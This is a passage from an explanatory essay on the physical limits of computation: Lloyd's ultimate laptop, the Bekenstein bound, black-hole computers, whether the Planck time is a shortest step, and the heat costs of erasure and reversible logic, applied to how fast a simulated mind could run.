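2. The entropy of such radiation is 4*E*/(3*T*), or 2.04 × 10^8 joules per kelvin.
3. Dividing by *k*_B ln 2 gives 2.13 × 10^31 bits.
4. Dividing 5.4 × 10^50 operations per second by this number of bits gives about 2.5 × 10^19 operations per bit per second.

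The choice of light has little effect on the result, since ten thousand times as many kinds of particle would increase the memory only tenfold. Each bit flips at a rate of about a third of *k*_B*T*/ħ, so a hotter computer flips its bits faster.

The calculation uses thermal equilibrium only to count the available states. While it computes, the laptop is in one definite state with zero entropy, although to an outside observer it would look like a plasma at over half a billion kelvin. Lloyd and Ng (2004), in *Black Hole Computers*, point out that converting a kilogram of matter completely to energy would release as much energy as a 20-megaton hydrogen bomb.

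The invented mind described earlier needs 10^15 operations and 10^6 serial steps per subjective second. The laptop's total rate would allow a speed-up factor of 5 × 10^35. But if the energy is spread evenly and each serial step takes one flip, the serial steps limit the speed-up to a factor of about 2.5 × 10^13.

Even that ignores the time signals take to travel. Light takes about 3 × 10^-10 seconds to cross ten centimetres, and in that time each bit flips about ten billion times. During a single flip, light travels little further than the neighbouring particle. Distant parts of the laptop therefore work almost independently, which is a poor fit for a mind whose parts need one another's results at every step. A smaller machine would shorten the delay by bringing the parts closer together.

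### The Bekenstein bound

Shrinking the machine reduces its memory. For a box of light with a fixed energy, the number of bits is proportional to the fourth root of the volume. Compressing the laptop from a litre to a cubic millimetre would make the time light takes to cross it 100 times shorter, but would also cut its memory by a factor of about 32. Each remaining bit would flip about 32 times faster.

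In 1981 the physicist Jacob Bekenstein proposed a general limit on the information *I*, in bits, that a system of energy *E* can hold inside a sphere of radius *R*:

*I* ≤ 2π*ER*/(ħ*c* ln 2).

The argument relies on the entropy and temperature of black holes. A black hole's entropy is proportional to the area of its horizon, the surface past which nothing can return. Larger black holes are colder, and all of them slowly give off Hawking radiation. In *Black holes and information theory*, Bekenstein derives a weak form of the bound by imagining an object falling into a black hole.

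1. The object has radius *R*, energy *E* and entropy *S*, and the hole is a few times larger. The object starts far enough away that the hole radiates exactly the energy *E* while it falls.
2. Afterwards the hole has the same mass as before, and therefore the same entropy. The object's entropy has vanished from the outside world, and the radiation has added an entropy of roughly *E*/*T*, where *T* is the temperature of the hole.
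3. Total entropy cannot decrease, so *S* can be at most about *E*/*T*.
4. The hole's temperature is proportional to ħ*c* divided by its radius, which is only a few times *R*. Hence *S* is at most a constant times *k*_B*ER*/(ħ*c*).

The argument depends on gravity, but the gravitational constant cancels out. This version of the argument leaves the bound's numerical factor uncertain. Bekenstein's original argument gave 2π, and with that value an uncharged, non-rotating black hole meets the bound exactly.

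Most objects store far less information than the Bekenstein bound allows. Bekenstein calculates that a compact disc could hold about 10^40 bits, whereas the technology of the time stored 10^10. For the ultimate laptop, the bound is about 10^42 bits, far above Lloyd's estimate of 2 × 10^31. Bekenstein also cites a tighter bound for ordinary extensive systems, whose entropy grows in proportion to their size. This bound scales as (*ER*/ħ*c*)^(3/4) and gives about 10^31 bits for the laptop, in line with Lloyd's estimate.

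The bound is more firmly established under some interpretations than others. Bekenstein wrote in *How does the entropy/information bound work?* that no one still disputed it for complete, isolated systems with weak gravity, and he answered several proposed counterexamples. In one, the physicist Don Page imagined a sphere divided into *n* nested conducting shells, with a single photon in one of them. Adding shells gives the photon more places to be, which raises its entropy but not its energy. Bekenstein replied that the shells can block light only if they contain enough charged particles, and that the mass of those particles raises the limit much faster than the extra shells raise the entropy.

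Hayden and Wang (2023), in *What exactly does Bekenstein bound?*, are more cautious about the Bekenstein bound. They accept a version proved by the physicist Horacio Casini, which concerns how well a measurement inside a region can distinguish a state from empty space. They call the broader reading, as a limit on all information that matter can carry, "folklore rather than established fact." In their model, ordinary bits and qubits sent to an accelerating receiver obey the bound. Zero-bits, a weaker quantum resource useful for identifying states, can exceed it unless both sender and receiver have limited space and energy. A digital mind would store ordinary bits, so this exception does not obviously help it. Borsten and Kim (2026), in *Limits to Computational Acceleration Imposed by Quantum Field Theory and Quantum Gravity*, treat the bound as a limit on how much memory fits into a given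 space.

### Compression to a black hole

A kilogram of matter becomes a black hole when its radius shrinks to 2*Gm*/*c*², or 1.5 × 10^-27 metres, about a trillionth of the radius of a proton. Its energy has not changed, so Lloyd's limit is still 5.4 × 10^50 operations per second, but its memory has fallen to 3.8 × 10^16 bits, or about five petabytes. Each bit can therefore flip once every 7 × 10^-35 seconds. A signal can travel around the horizon to the opposite side in about a fifth of that time.

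For this reason Lloyd calls the black hole a serial computer. Each step can now depend on the results of the previous step anywhere in the machine. The word "serial" can mislead, because all 10^16 or so bits still flip at every step.

Even this connection may take more than one step. *Complexity, action, and black holes* (Brown, Roberts and colleagues, 2015) reviews work on how quickly a small disturbance spreads through all of a black hole's degrees of freedom. The time grows with the logarithm of the number of degrees of freedom. Physicists derived the formula for black holes in a differently curved spacetime, but if it also holds for the one-kilogram black hole, the disturbance takes about five flips to spread.

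Gravity also limits the total rate of computation in machines heavier than a kilogram. Hsu's *Physical limits on information processing* combines the Margolus–Levitin theorem with the conjecture that any mass squeezed within roughly its black-hole radius must collapse. The largest mass that avoids collapse, and therefore the highest total rate, is proportional to the machine's radius. Doubling a machine's width only doubles its maximum rate, even though its volume grows eightfold. A one-litre machine could have at most about seven times the mass of the Earth and perform at most about 2 × 10^76 operations per second.

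At any mass, the more memory a computer has, the lower its maximum processing frequency. According to *Clocks, computers, black holes, spacetime foam, and holographic principle*, the number of bits in a simple computer times the square of its processing frequency cannot exceed about 10^86 per second squared, and black holes roughly reach this limit. At the limit, a mind that needs a hundred times as much memory must run at a tenth of the processing frequency.

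### A short life and an unreadable answer

Lloyd estimates that a one-kilogram black hole would evaporate in about 10^-19 seconds, which is long enough for about 10^32 operations. The lifetime depends on how many kinds of particle the hole can radiate at 10^23 kelvin, and nobody knows that number. Lloyd and Ng give a lifetime of 10^-21 seconds, while a formula in *Physical complexity and black hole quantum computers* (Reilly and Lloyd, 2025) gives about 8 × 10^-17 seconds.

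If the black hole lasted 10^-19 seconds, each bit could flip about 1.4 × 10^15 times, and the invented mind would experience about 45 years, or about five months if the hole lasted only 10^-21 seconds. This again assumes one flip per serial step, and also that someone could load the mind into the hole.

Physicists have not settled whether anyone could retrieve the results of a black hole's computation. Stephen Hawking's original calculation implied that the hole's radiation is random and carries no information about its contents. Most physicists, eventually including Hawking, came to think that the radiation does carry this information, in scrambled form. If so, a programmer could encode the input in the matter that forms the hole and recover the output from the radiation.

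According to Reilly and Lloyd, the radiation a black hole emits early on looks completely random. The result of the computation begins to become available only after about half of the hole's lifetime, and extracting it would require a suitable measurement on all the radiation emitted up to then. Other researchers have suggested that the hole's dynamics work like encryption, which would make unscrambling the radiation an enormous computation. Reilly and Lloyd find it hard to imagine, even in principle, how anyone could program such a hole and decode its result.

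They also find that correcting errors appears intractable, because the black hole performs far more operations in its lifetime than it has bits to record errors. For one kilogram, their scaling implies that the hole could record errors in at most about one operation in 10^15.

Brown and colleagues conjecture that black holes are the fastest computers in nature, but admit that there is "no tight argument" for this, unlike for the claim that black holes store information most densely. Even if the conjecture is true, a black hole performs only its own transformation at top speed. Using it to play chess would require translating the position into infalling matter and the radiation into a move. For most problems, they expect this translation to take at least as much computing as solving the problem directly. Simulating a mind would presumably face the same obstacle, unless the black hole's dynamics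 happened to resemble the mind's program.

### A kilogram that remains ordinary matter

Lloyd also gives figures for a computer that does not convert its mass into radiation. A kilogram of ordinary matter contains about 10^25 atomic nuclei, each of which could store one bit. The electromagnetic interactions between nuclei and electrons would allow about 10^15 operations per bit per second, corresponding to about one electronvolt per bit, a typical energy for a chemical bond. The total is 10^40 operations per second. The ultimate laptop is about 5 × 10^10 times faster because nearly all of the energy in ordinary matter remains in the mass of its particles, where it is unavailable for computation.

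| One kilogram as | Bits | Operations per second | Flips per bit per second | Flips per bit while a signal crosses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ordinary matter, one litre | 10^25 | 10^40 | 10^15 | 3 × 10^5 |
| ultimate laptop | 2 × 10^31 | 5.4 × 10^50 | 2.5 × 10^19 | 10^10 |
| black hole | 3.8 × 10^16 | 5.4 × 10^50 | 1.4 × 10^34 | 0.2 |

The row for ordinary matter is the most relevant to building a real computer. Such a computer would not need the temperatures of an explosion, and physicists have already stored bits on single nuclei and atoms. Getting data in and out would still be hard. At 10^12 bits per second, reading 10^23 bits one at a time would take over 3,000 years, so the machine would need a vast number of parallel connections.

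### Which real systems reach the bound

Reilly and Lloyd state that quantum computers already operate at the Margolus–Levitin limit. Lloyd and Reilly (2025), in *Natural Intelligence*, say the same without qualification, but the longer discussion in the paper on physical complexity adds the condition that *E* is the energy of the interactions that carry out the gates. If *E* included the device's mass-energy, the same computer would fall short of the limit by many orders of magnitude.

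A device can reach the limit in this sense and still be slow. The superconducting qubit that Zhu and colleagues tested reached it, but the qubit had so little energy that it took 40 nanoseconds to flip, far longer than a modern transistor takes.

Reilly and Lloyd use photosynthesis as their example from biology. A leaf absorbs a photon and moves the captured energy between molecules through a quantum-mechanical process that can run as fast as its energy permits. Most other information processing in living things is much slower than this bound.

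Conventional electronics also falls far short of the limit, because each logic gate moves millions of electrons. Reilly and Lloyd estimate that a modern transistor dissipates about 10^-16 joules per operation. By the Margolus–Levitin formula, that energy would permit 6 × 10^17 flips per second, hundreds of thousands of times more than a device that switches in a picosecond can perform. The gap is much wider if the limit is calculated from the device's whole mass. According to Brown and colleagues, a 100-gram processor from 2015 performs 10^12 operations per second, while its mass would allow roughly 10^50.

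### Ceilings, not designs

Lloyd's totals assume that someone can prepare the machine's exact state, guide it through every step and isolate it from all outside disturbance, even when it is as hot as a nuclear explosion. Today's quantum computers run at low energies because that makes them controllable. Lloyd notes that almost any quantum system with controllable interactions can in principle run any program, but leaves open whether such control is possible under these extreme conditions. His estimate of the heat from correcting errors suggests that a working machine would have to run below the maximum speed.

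Raw operations can be of little use without control, as a particle collider shows. Lloyd considers two heavy nuclei that collide at nearly the speed of light. By his formulas, the collision has time for about 10^4 operations on about 10^4 bits. Physicists could "program" it to some extent by preparing the nuclei, but it would compute only its own outcome. The ultimate laptop's 5.4 × 10^50 operations per second is likewise an upper limit for a kilogram of matter, and Lloyd does not guarantee that any machine will reach it.

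## Whether the Planck time is a shortest possible step

By the Margolus–Levitin formula, a single gate holding a kilogram's entire energy would flip in far less than the Planck time. In 1999, Sandberg called the Planck time "perhaps the ultimate limit to switching" because spacetime seems to lose its smoothness at that scale. The Planck time might be where known physics stops working, the shortest interval a clock can resolve, or the length of a tick if time itself is discrete. Only discrete time would directly forbid a faster step, and it has the least evidence of the three.

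### Units from three constants

Max Planck noticed in 1899 that *c*, ħ and *G* can be combined into a complete system of units. The unit of time is a product of their powers, *c*^a ħ^b *G*^d, with exponents chosen so that only seconds remain. Kilograms cancel if *d* = *b*, and metres cancel if *a* = −5*b*. That leaves seconds to the power 2*b*, so *b* must be 1/2. The same method gives the other units.

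| Planck unit | Formula | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Length | √(ħ*G*/*c*³) | 1.6 × 10^-35 metres |
| Time | √(ħ*G*/*c*⁵) | 5.4 × 10^-44 seconds |
| Mass | √(ħ*c*/*G*) | 2.2 × 10^-8 kilograms |
| Energy | √(ħ*c*⁵/*G*) | 2.0 × 10^9 joules |

The Planck length is the distance light travels in one Planck time.

This method is called dimensional analysis. The philosopher Caspar Jacobs (2025) illustrates it with a pendulum in *Does Quantum Gravity Happen at the Planck Scale?* If the period depends at most on the string's length *l*, the weight's mass and the gravitational acceleration *g*, it must be proportional to √(*l*/*g*), but dimensional analysis doesn't give the factor of 2π in front. Similarly, any time that depends only on *c*, ħ and *G* must be some number multiplied by the Planck time, but that number could be huge or tiny.

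The method also cannot show that these three constants are the right ones. Jacobs cites the physicist Frank Wilczek, who built an equally complete system from ħ, *c* and the mass of the proton. Its unit of length is about 10^19 times the Planck length. Nothing in the method makes a unit a minimum, either. For example, many things are lighter than the Planck mass, which is about 22 micrograms.

### A gate that collapses under its own energy

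A better argument for a floor asks what a very fast switch would have to be like.

1. A gate that switches in time *t* needs an energy of at least *E* = πħ/(2*t*), by the quantum speed limit.
2. Energy *E* confined within a radius of 2*GE*/*c*⁴ collapses into a black hole. The gate's radius must therefore exceed πħ*G*/(*c*⁴*t*).
3. For the gate to work as a unit, light must be able to travel from its centre to its edge within *t*, so its radius can be at most *ct*.
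4. Both conditions can hold only if *ct* is greater than πħ*G*/(*c*⁴*t*), which means that *t* > √π × √(ħ*G*/*c*⁵), or about 1.8 Planck times.

A switch that took one Planck time to flip would need 3 × 10^9 joules, roughly the chemical energy in 90 litres of petrol. Light travels only one Planck length in that time, so the switch would lie inside the event horizon around that much energy, which has a radius of about three Planck lengths.

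Under these assumptions, the fastest possible gate has a little less than the Planck energy. Adding more energy makes the gate slower, because the radius of the horizon grows with energy and light takes longer to cover it. For a mass of one kilogram, light would need 5 × 10^-36 seconds, or about 90 million Planck times.

Favalli (2025), in *Relativistic limits on the discretization and temporal resolution of a quantum clock*, combines the same ingredients but sets the clock's diameter, rather than its radius, equal to the distance light travels in one tick. The result is √(2π) Planck times, or about 2.5, and about 5 for a clock with evenly spaced energy levels. The argument therefore supports only an approximate floor of a few Planck times.

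Without the condition about light, Favalli's inequality restricts only the product of a clock's size and the duration of its tick. A clock one metre across, holding almost enough energy to collapse, could reach an orthogonal state in about 5 × 10^-78 seconds. But its parts could not use one another's results in that time, so this would not speed up a chain of steps that depend on results from elsewhere in the machine.

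Jordan's machine avoids the energy condition because it does not reach a new orthogonal state at every gate. His alternative limit, the distance between neighbouring qubits divided by the speed of light, would still apply. If qubits could be no closer together than a Planck length, that limit would be one Planck time.

The collapse condition is also not certain. Hsu reports that computer simulations of astrophysical systems and calculations for colliding particles support it. Adler (2010), in *Six easy roads to the Planck scale*, cautions that it is not settled for mass shaped like a needle or a pancake. Jacobs adds that if space has extra dimensions of a suitable size, black holes could form at energies of around a teraelectronvolt, about 10^-16 of the Planck energy. The shortest possible step would then be far longer, roughly 10^-27 seconds.

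### Whether known physics stops working

The collapse argument applies quantum mechanics and general relativity together at the scale where many physicists expect the combination to fail. Jacobs examines five arguments for that expectation and finds one more convincing than the rest. That argument treats gravity as a quantum field, as physicists do the other forces, and calculates corrections to Newton's law. The first quantum correction is proportional to (Planck length/distance)². At the width of a proton, it changes the force by less than one part in 10^38. Near the Planck length, it is as large as the original force. The infinitely many further corrections are just as large there, so the calculation no longer gives a usable prediction. The textbook authors Joseph Polchinski and Anthony Zee both conclude that the theory breaks down at that scale.

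Jacobs objects that the calculation assumes gravity has the same constant ħ as every other quantum field. This assumption is fairly mild. He acknowledges that a different constant for gravity would have observable effects once the calculation includes matter, unless the method of calculation also changed.

Other physicists make weaker claims. Steven Weinberg wrote only that new physics must appear at or below the Planck energy, so known physics could break down at times longer than the Planck time. David Tong argues that particles colliding well above the Planck energy form a large black hole, which general relativity describes correctly from the outside. *Planck-scale physics* says it is plausible but by no means certain that Planck's units will be significant in a future theory.

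A breakdown of current theories at the Planck time would mean that nobody can yet calculate how a faster switch would behave, not that a faster switch is impossible.

### Whether anyone could measure a shorter interval

One of Adler's thought experiments measures a distance by timing a pulse of light that bounces back from the far end. The pulse cannot measure the distance more precisely than about its own wavelength λ. A pulse with a shorter wavelength is more precise but carries more energy, and the gravity of that energy distorts the distance by about (Planck length)²/λ. The sum of the two errors is smallest when λ equals the Planck length. The total error is then about two Planck lengths, which light travels in about two Planck times.

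Adler suggests that, from an operational perspective, the Planck length may be the shortest distance with any physical meaning. C. Alden Mead, who defended a "fundamental length" in 1964, defined it more carefully as "a limitation on the possibility of measurement." Jacobs sides with this narrower reading, which is the only one the thought experiment supports, since a limit on what people can measure does not imply that nothing happens on a smaller scale.

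Clocks that must run for a long time face a stricter limit. A clock's position becomes more uncertain as it runs, which blurs the moment at which a light signal reads it. A heavier clock drifts less but has a larger horizon. Favalli balances these two effects and finds that a clock running for a time *T* cannot resolve intervals shorter than about 1.3 × *T*^(1/3) × (Planck time)^(2/3). For a clock that runs for one second, this is 2 × 10^-29 seconds, more than 10^14 Planck times. *Fundamental bound for time measurements and minimum uncertainty clocks* (2020) also derives a limit that grows with the time measured. For a measurement of one second, it puts the limit ten orders of magnitude below the accuracy of the best clocks.

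Mattei and Castro-Ruiz (2026) show in *Quantum limits of a space-time reference frame* that, even without gravity, a more precise clock's position spreads faster, because the energy spread it needs also makes its mass uncertain.

Adler notes an objection to this kind of limit: contact with the surroundings might make the clock behave classically and so prevent the spreading. The limit also concerns a device that keeps accurate time throughout its run. A computer only needs to carry out its steps in the right order, and its gates can trigger one another without keeping accurate time.

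Favalli's analysis also distinguishes a limit on measuring time from time being discrete. A measurement can tell apart only a limited number of a clock's states with certainty, but the clock's readings can include overlapping states that are arbitrarily close together. Time can therefore be continuous even if no clock can resolve it perfectly.

### Whether time comes in ticks

If time advanced in indivisible steps, no computer could complete an operation in less time than one step. Proponents of "digital physics," which treats the universe as a kind of computer, suppose that space is a grid and time advances in regular ticks. In *An experiment to test the discreteness of time*, Christodoulou, Di Biagio and Martin-Dussaud (2020) consider this idea worth testing but say that no theory of quantum gravity so far supports evenly spaced ticks.

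Two research programmes propose less regular kinds of discreteness. *The causal set approach to quantum gravity* (Surya, 2019) reviews causal set theory, in which spacetime consists of separate events linked by cause and effect. A finite region contains a finite number of events, but they are scattered irregularly, so there is no universal time step. Loop quantum gravity gives areas and volumes discrete values, but physicists have not proved that it does the same for time.

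Even if durations were discrete, they would not have to be one Planck time apart. Christodoulou and colleagues consider the possibility that durations are √*n* Planck times for whole numbers *n*. The gaps would then shrink as durations grew, to about 10^-84 seconds for durations near one millisecond.

### Timing light from distant explosions

A regular grid would conflict with Lorentz invariance, the principle that the laws of physics are the same for all observers in uniform motion. Higher-energy light, which has a shorter wavelength, might then travel at a slightly different speed from lower-energy light. In the simplest case the fractional change in speed is *E*/*E*_QG, where *E* is the photon's energy and *E*_QG is an unknown energy scale, perhaps the Planck energy of 1.22 × 10^19 gigaelectronvolts (GeV).

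Such a change is minute, but it can build up over the billions of years that light takes to reach us from gamma-ray bursts, which are brief and very distant explosions. *Minimal-length kinematics of coherent light and a proposed two-color vacuum chronoscopy* (2026) calculates an effective travel time of 4.58 × 10^17 seconds for one such distance. If *E*_QG were the Planck energy, a 30 GeV photon would arrive about 1.1 seconds later than a low-energy photon emitted at the same moment.

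Astronomers have not found delays of this size. *Multi-TeV Gamma Rays from GRB 221009A* (2025) reports that the Fermi space telescope's observations of one burst require *E*_QG to exceed 9.3 × 10^19 GeV, over seven times the Planck energy. Data from LHAASO, a Chinese gamma-ray observatory, on a burst in 2022 require it to exceed about six times the Planck energy. If high-energy photons travelled faster than ordinary light, they would decay into electrons and positrons on the way. *Constraints on Lorentz Invariance Violation from PeV Gamma Rays of Cygnus X-3* (2026) sets limits based on some extremely energetic photons that reached LHAASO intact.

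Song and Ma (2025), in *Lorentz Invariance Violation from Gamma-Ray Bursts*, disagree. From 17 high-energy photons in ten bursts, they estimate *E*_QG at 3 × 10^17 GeV and reject a constant speed of light at 3.1 standard deviations. Their estimate of *E*_QG is about 300 times below the Fermi limit. The result also depends on when the photons left their sources, which nobody can observe directly. They infer that the high-energy photons left first.

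Ofengeim and Piran (2025), in *The 300 TeV photon from GRB 221009A*, analyse a photon that a ground-based detector recorded about 75 minutes after the 2022 burst began. They find that a speed change proportional to the square of the photon's energy could explain both its late arrival and why background light had not absorbed it, while a change proportional to the energy does not appear to fit. The evidence is a single photon, which may not have come from the burst.

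The timing results are evidence against a regular grid that would slow light in proportion to its energy, but not against every kind of discreteness. *Quantum Gravity Phenomenology, Lorentz Invariance and Discreteness* explains that causal sets respect Lorentz invariance because their irregular arrangement has no preferred direction. *Generalization of the Theory of Relativity Based on Finsler Geometry* (2026) describes a model with a fundamental mass scale in which light of every energy travels at the same speed, so the timing of bursts cannot constrain it.

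### Looking for a fundamental period

Atomic clocks offer a different test. *Physical implications of a fundamental period of time* (Wendel, Martínez and Bojowald, 2020) models time as a physical system that oscillates and interacts with everything that changes. If the oscillation were too slow, the ticks of an atomic clock would vary in length. Strontium clocks tick about every two femtoseconds with a relative precision of 10^-19, so in this model the fundamental period must be shorter than 10^-33 seconds.

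*Relational evolution with oscillating clocks* (2021) reports that the shortest directly measured interval was 2.47 × 10^-19 seconds, the time light takes to cross a hydrogen molecule. The indirect limit is far stricter but still about 2 × 10^10 Planck times, and it is only an upper bound on a period that may not exist. Even in the model, the oscillating variable moves smoothly between its turning points, so its period is not a shortest step.

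Christodoulou and Rovelli (2018), in *On the possibility of experimental detection of the discreteness of time*, proposed a way to look for ticks at the Planck time itself. Time runs slightly slower close to a mass. If a particle of mass *m* takes two paths at once, one nearer to a second mass, the two parts of its quantum state drift out of phase by

(*m*/Planck mass) × (difference in elapsed time/Planck time).

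A particle with a hundredth of the Planck mass would therefore turn a time difference of one Planck time into a phase difference of 0.01 radians, which experimenters could detect by repeating the measurement many times. If time differences came only in whole Planck times, the phase difference would increase in steps instead of smoothly.

Christodoulou and colleagues worked out a simplified version in a 2020 paper. A speck of 3 × 10^-10 kilograms would fall for a tenth of a second on two paths 100 nanometres apart, with another speck ten times heavier 17 to 54 centimetres away. Collecting 100 data points, each requiring about a million drops, would take about a year. The apparatus would have to be colder than 4 kelvin, in a vacuum of 10^-17 pascals, and a bee flying 230 metres away would disturb it. The team still considers the experiment feasible in the foreseeable future. Smooth results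 would rule out evenly spaced Planck-time differences, but random variation could still hide the irregular ticks of a causal set.

### Quantum speed limits and quantum computers as probes

Two recent proposals would use computation, or the theorems that limit it, to study the Planck scale. One is by Wani and Al-Kuwari (2025), who calculate in *Quantum Speed Limit as a Sensitive Probe of Planck-Scale Effects* how a minimum length would alter the quantum speed limits. In their model, a minimum length adds a term to the energy that grows with the fourth power of momentum, and this extra energy would slightly speed up quantum evolution.

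The size of the effect depends on a number β₀, which would be about 1 if the minimum were the Planck length. Measurements with single atoms show only that β₀ is below 6.5 × 10^51, which permits a minimum length as large as about a nanometre, wider than an atom. Data from a superconducting resonator lower the bound to 1.6 × 10^35. Wani and Al-Kuwari estimate that an experiment with a 40-kilogram test mass could lower it to between 10^3 and 10^5, which corresponds to roughly 30 to 300 Planck lengths.

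Katz and Kotler (2026), in *Probing the Planck scale with quantum computation*, propose to test whether the universe runs on classical rules at the Planck scale, as in some versions of digital physics. They count a quantum computer with *n* logical qubits (qubits protected by error correction) as doing the equivalent of at least 2^*n* classical operations. If every Planck volume in a 1,000-cubic-metre laboratory performed one classical operation per Planck time for a year, the total would be about 2^525. A working computer with more than 525 logical qubits would therefore do more than classical machinery of that density could do in the laboratory in that year.

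A defender of classical rules could reply that the laboratory draws on the rest of the universe, so Katz and Kotler count every operation since the Big Bang that could have influenced the result, including the connections between operations, and arrive at 1,609 qubits. They expect machines built to break 2,048-bit RSA encryption to exceed that number. Experiments so far have used at most a few dozen logical qubits.

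The main weakness is that the classical rules might reach the same answer with far fewer than 2^*n* operations, since faster classical factoring methods exist and researchers may find others. Katz and Kotler reply that the rules would also have to reproduce the machine's intermediate steps, which engineers test separately. Success would be strong evidence against classical ticks at the Planck scale, but time could still be discrete in a fully quantum-mechanical theory.

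### How far below a mind's steps the scale lies

For a simulated mind, the size of the Planck time matters more than whether it is a true minimum. The table compares it with some longer times, including Sandberg's estimates for molecular switches and for switches that use nuclear reactions. Molecular switches break apart if they switch much faster than 10^15 times per second.

| Process or limit | Seconds | Planck times |
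|---|---|---|
| Nerve spike | 10^-3 | 2 × 10^40 |
| Fastest molecular switch | 10^-15 | 2 × 10^28 |
| Light crossing a hydrogen molecule | 2.5 × 10^-19 | 5 × 10^24 |
| Switch using nuclear reactions | 4 × 10^-24 | 7 × 10^19 |
| Wendel and colleagues' upper bound on a fundamental period | 10^-33 | 2 × 10^10 |
| Floor from the gate-collapse argument | 10^-43 | 1.8 |

One millisecond, the timescale of a neuron's signal, contains about 2 × 10^40 Planck times, and no known brain process needs steps anywhere near as short as the Planck time. At one step every 1.8 Planck times, the invented mind described earlier could run 10^37 times faster than a human brain, far faster than Lloyd's ultimate laptop would allow.

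## How errors and heat limit fast computation

Heat becomes a problem for fast computers long before the duration of their steps approaches the Planck time. The quantum speed limits depend on the energy a machine contains, which it can in principle reuse indefinitely. But a computer that erases information or corrects errors also turns energy into heat, which has to leave through its surface. Its speed depends on how much heat each step releases and how quickly the surface can shed it.

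### Why erasing a bit releases heat

In the 1950s John von Neumann speculated that every logical operation in a computer at temperature *T* releases at least *k*_B*T* ln 2 of heat. As Lloyd recounts, the physicist Rolf Landauer later showed that this minimum applies only to operations that lose information.

1. A memory holds a bit that is equally likely to be 0 or 1. It can be in either of two distinguishable physical states, so its entropy is *k*_B ln 2.
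2. Erasure sets the bit to 0 whatever it was before. Only one state remains, and the entropy of the memory falls to zero.
3. The laws of physics never take two different states of an isolated system to the same state. The difference between the old 0 and the old 1 must therefore survive somewhere. If no other bit records it, it survives in the random motion of the surrounding molecules.
4. The entropy of the surroundings therefore rises by at least *k*_B ln 2, which at temperature *T* requires at least *k*_B*T* ln 2 of heat.

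Erasing one bit at 300 kelvin releases at least 2.9 × 10^-21 joules of heat, the Landauer limit. A NOT gate can avoid releasing this heat because its input can be recovered from its output. An AND gate that discards its inputs can't avoid it, because it loses information. If its two input bits are random, the output carries only 0.81 bits of information, so the gate loses about 1.2 bits each time.

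Erasing a bit at the Landauer limit releases very little heat. The hypothetical mind from earlier sections needs 10^15 operations per subjective second. If each operation erased one bit at this limit, the mind would release about 3 microwatts of heat at normal speed and 3 watts when sped up a million times. Real devices release far more, and the excess usually grows with speed.

### Computing without erasure

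The Toffoli gate, which flips its third bit only if the first two are both 1, shows how a computer can avoid erasing anything. No two inputs give the same output, so the gate loses no information. If its three input bits are *X*, *Y* and *Z*, these fixed values turn it into ordinary gates:

| Fixed inputs | Result | Ordinary gate |
|---|---|---|
| *Z* = 0 | third output is *X* AND *Y* | AND |
| *X* = *Y* = 1 | third output is the opposite of *Z* | NOT |
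| *Y* = 1, *Z* = 0 | first and third outputs both equal *X* | copier |

The AND gate made this way also outputs *X* and *Y*, which the program may no longer need. A program with a million gates could leave about a million unwanted bits, and erasing them would release the heat that the reversible gates had avoided. In 1973 Charles Bennett of IBM found a way to clear them without erasure. The computer runs the program forwards, copies the answer onto blank bits, and then runs the program backwards. The backward run returns every unwanted bit to its known starting value and leaves only the input and the answer. In principle, a logic gate can therefore take energy from a store such as a battery and return all of it after each operation. Edward Fredkin and Tommaso Toffoli discovered reversible computation independently.

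The simplest version of Bennett's method doubles the number of steps and needs enough memory for the program's whole history. Bennett later reduced the memory by saving snapshots of the computation at intervals and undoing the work between them. Sandberg gives the general result that a program taking *N* steps and *M* bits of memory can be made reversible with steps proportional to *N* and memory proportional to *MN*^a. The programmer can make *a* as small as they like, but a smaller *a* requires more steps. With snapshots nested five levels deep, a program of 10^15 steps would need about 32 times as many steps and room for about 5,000 snapshots at once. The extra steps would reduce a simulated mind's speed-up factor unless additional processors could do much of the undoing in parallel.

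A mind that observes the outside world also takes in information that it cannot uncompute, because it cannot reverse the outside events that produced it. It must store this information forever or erase it. Erasing a gigabyte at the Landauer limit at room temperature would release only about 2 × 10^-11 joules of heat.

### Why fast steps release more heat

Reversible logic removes the Landauer minimum but not electrical resistance. Thornton (2026), in *RENESIS*, compares two ways of charging a wire inside a chip. A conventional chip connects the wire suddenly to a supply at voltage *V*. If the wire has capacitance *C*, the resistance in the path turns ½*CV*² of energy into heat, however quickly the wire charges. When the wire switches back, the chip drains the stored charge to ground and recovers none of it.

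An adiabatic circuit raises the supply voltage gradually instead, so that the voltage on the wire keeps up with it and little energy is lost on the way. If the path has resistance *R* and the ramp lasts a time *τ*, much longer than *RC*, the heat is

(*RC*/*τ*) × *CV*².

The charge flows back into the supply when the voltage ramps down. A ramp lasting 100 times *RC* releases a fiftieth as much heat as a conventional transition. Halving the speed halves both the heat per step and the number of steps per second, so the power falls to a quarter. Twice as many chips at half the speed therefore do the same work for half the power, as Hannah Earley, a co-founder of the London company Vaire Computing, explains in an article by FirstPrinciples.

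That tradeoff keeps the total number of operations per second the same but halves the number that can be done in sequence. It suits work that divides easily among many chips. A mind limited by steps that must happen one after another would run at half the speed.

Slowing down also lowers the heat per step only up to a point, after which the heat rises. Real adiabatic circuits lose a fixed amount of energy per cycle to imperfect switches, and current leaks for as long as the step lasts. Thornton's formula for the total heat therefore has one term that shrinks as *τ* grows, one that stays constant and one that rises.

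Erasure wastes an especially large amount of energy in such a circuit. Recovering the charge requires a conducting path back to the supply, and a gate that has lost its inputs has no such path. According to Thornton, the gate releases the full switching energy, about a million times the Landauer limit. Reilly and Lloyd use an estimate of 10^-16 joules per transistor operation, which would make the ratio about 35,000. In either case, reversible logic starts to save energy in these circuits at switching energies far above the Landauer limit.

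### Erasing a bit in a limited time

The Landauer cost is exact only for infinitely slow erasure. Proesmans, Ehrich and Bechhoefer (2020), in *Finite-time Landauer principle*, calculated the minimum work for a faster one. They model the bit as a particle that jiggles in a fluid-like environment and represents 0 on the left and 1 on the right. If its position has variance Var(*x*) and it diffuses at a rate *D*, the least work *W* for an erasure lasting *τ* satisfies

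ln 2 + Var(*x*)/(2*Dτ*) ≤ *W*/(*k*_B*T*) ≤ ln 2 + 2Var(*x*)/(*Dτ*).

The extra energy is needed to overcome friction. Moving the particle a distance Δ*x* in a time *τ* requires a speed of Δ*x*/*τ*. The friction force is proportional to that speed, so the work, force times distance, is proportional to (Δ*x*)²/*τ*. The upper and lower bounds differ by a factor of four because a fast erasure can push the particle just across the midline instead of all the way to the centre of the other side. This halves the distance and so quarters the work done against friction.

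This extra work depends on the device. A bit can be faster for the same heat if its two states are closer together or its surroundings offer less friction. Proesmans and colleagues found that the extra work in three earlier experiments was three to six times the theoretical minimum, so better control could have avoided much of it.

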